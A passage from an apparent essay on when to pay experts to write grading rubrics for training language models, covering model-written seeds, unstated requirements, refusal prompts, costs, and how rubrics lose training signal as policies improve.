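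Paying experts to write seeds is less certain to be worthwhile, because model-written seeds worked about as well as physicians' in InfiMed-ORBIT. The model-written seeds took 80 times as much computation as reusing the physicians' rubrics, but computation costs little compared with a physician's time. Tkachenko and colleagues gave their generator expert rubrics for other tasks in the same dataset and saw no improvement. They suggest that the tasks may have been too different, or that the generator's instructions already covered what it could learn from the examples. A developer could commission 20 or 30 seeds and check whether they change how rubrics rank the policy's responses before paying for hundreds.

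Experts are more valuable when users leave much of what they want unstated. In Sharma's tests, nearly half of the criteria that research agents failed involved unstated requirements or synthesizing information. Models that miss unstated requirements when they answer will probably miss many of them when they write rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* gives this as its main reason for having experts write its 1,000 training rubrics.

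The case for expert writing is also stronger when nobody has a trustworthy reference answer. Lau and colleagues asked bankers to rate models' work on their tasks, and the bankers considered none of it ready to send without changes. GPT-5.4, the best model they tested, is no longer current, but if any model with a similar record wrote the reference answer, its mistakes would carry over into the rubric. A single expert may not be enough either, because different bankers found different flaws in the same work.

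A similar problem arises when the policy is already about as capable as the best available generator. In the direct comparisons, the generators were much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter policies they helped to train, so their rubrics could include knowledge that the policies lacked. A company training its most capable model has no stronger model to use as the generator. It can still give the generator search tools, more computation or several of the policy's attempts to compare, but experts are one of the few sources of knowledge that its models don't already have, and such a company can most easily afford them.

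Requests that a model should refuse need human attention too, since generated rubrics often reward complying with them. At a minute per prompt, someone could sort all 1,000 prompts into those to answer and those to refuse in about 17 hours, for around $1,700. Experts could then write rubrics only for the harmful and borderline prompts.

The same approach works for other kinds of prompt. Writing rubrics for the 100 prompts where expertise matters most would cost $80,000 instead of $800,000. One way to find those prompts is to generate several rubrics for each prompt and check whether the rubrics rank the policy's responses differently. This would miss any requirement that all the generated rubrics omit, so experts should also read a random sample.

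### How long a rubric stays useful

Reuse makes expert rubrics cheaper. If ten training runs share the $800,000 set, each bears $80,000 of the cost. But the rubrics also lose value as policies improve, because fewer of their criteria distinguish between the responses in a group. If each of eight responses meets a criterion with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that their verdicts differ is

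$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 57% when $p$ is 0.9 and 8% when $p$ is 0.99. If a policy meets each of a rubric's 20 criteria 99% of the time, only one or two of them will affect a typical group.

A single new model version may remove much of a rubric's training signal. On the public ComplexConstraints benchmark, GPT-5.4 met every criterion on 4.9% of prompts and GPT-5.5 on 38.7%. If each prompt had about 21 equally hard, independent criteria, the share of criteria met would have risen from about 87% to 96%, and the chance that eight responses differ on a given criterion would have fallen from about 69% to 31%. This is only a rough estimate, because real criteria are neither independent nor equally hard.

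Harder prompts and subtler criteria will keep distinguishing between responses for longer, which is another reason to spend experts' time on them. When a rubric stops distinguishing between responses, a model can compare the policy's newest answers and propose more criteria for a few cents. Adding generated criteria to human rubrics has already improved trained policies, so a developer should probably try that before commissioning a new set of human rubrics.
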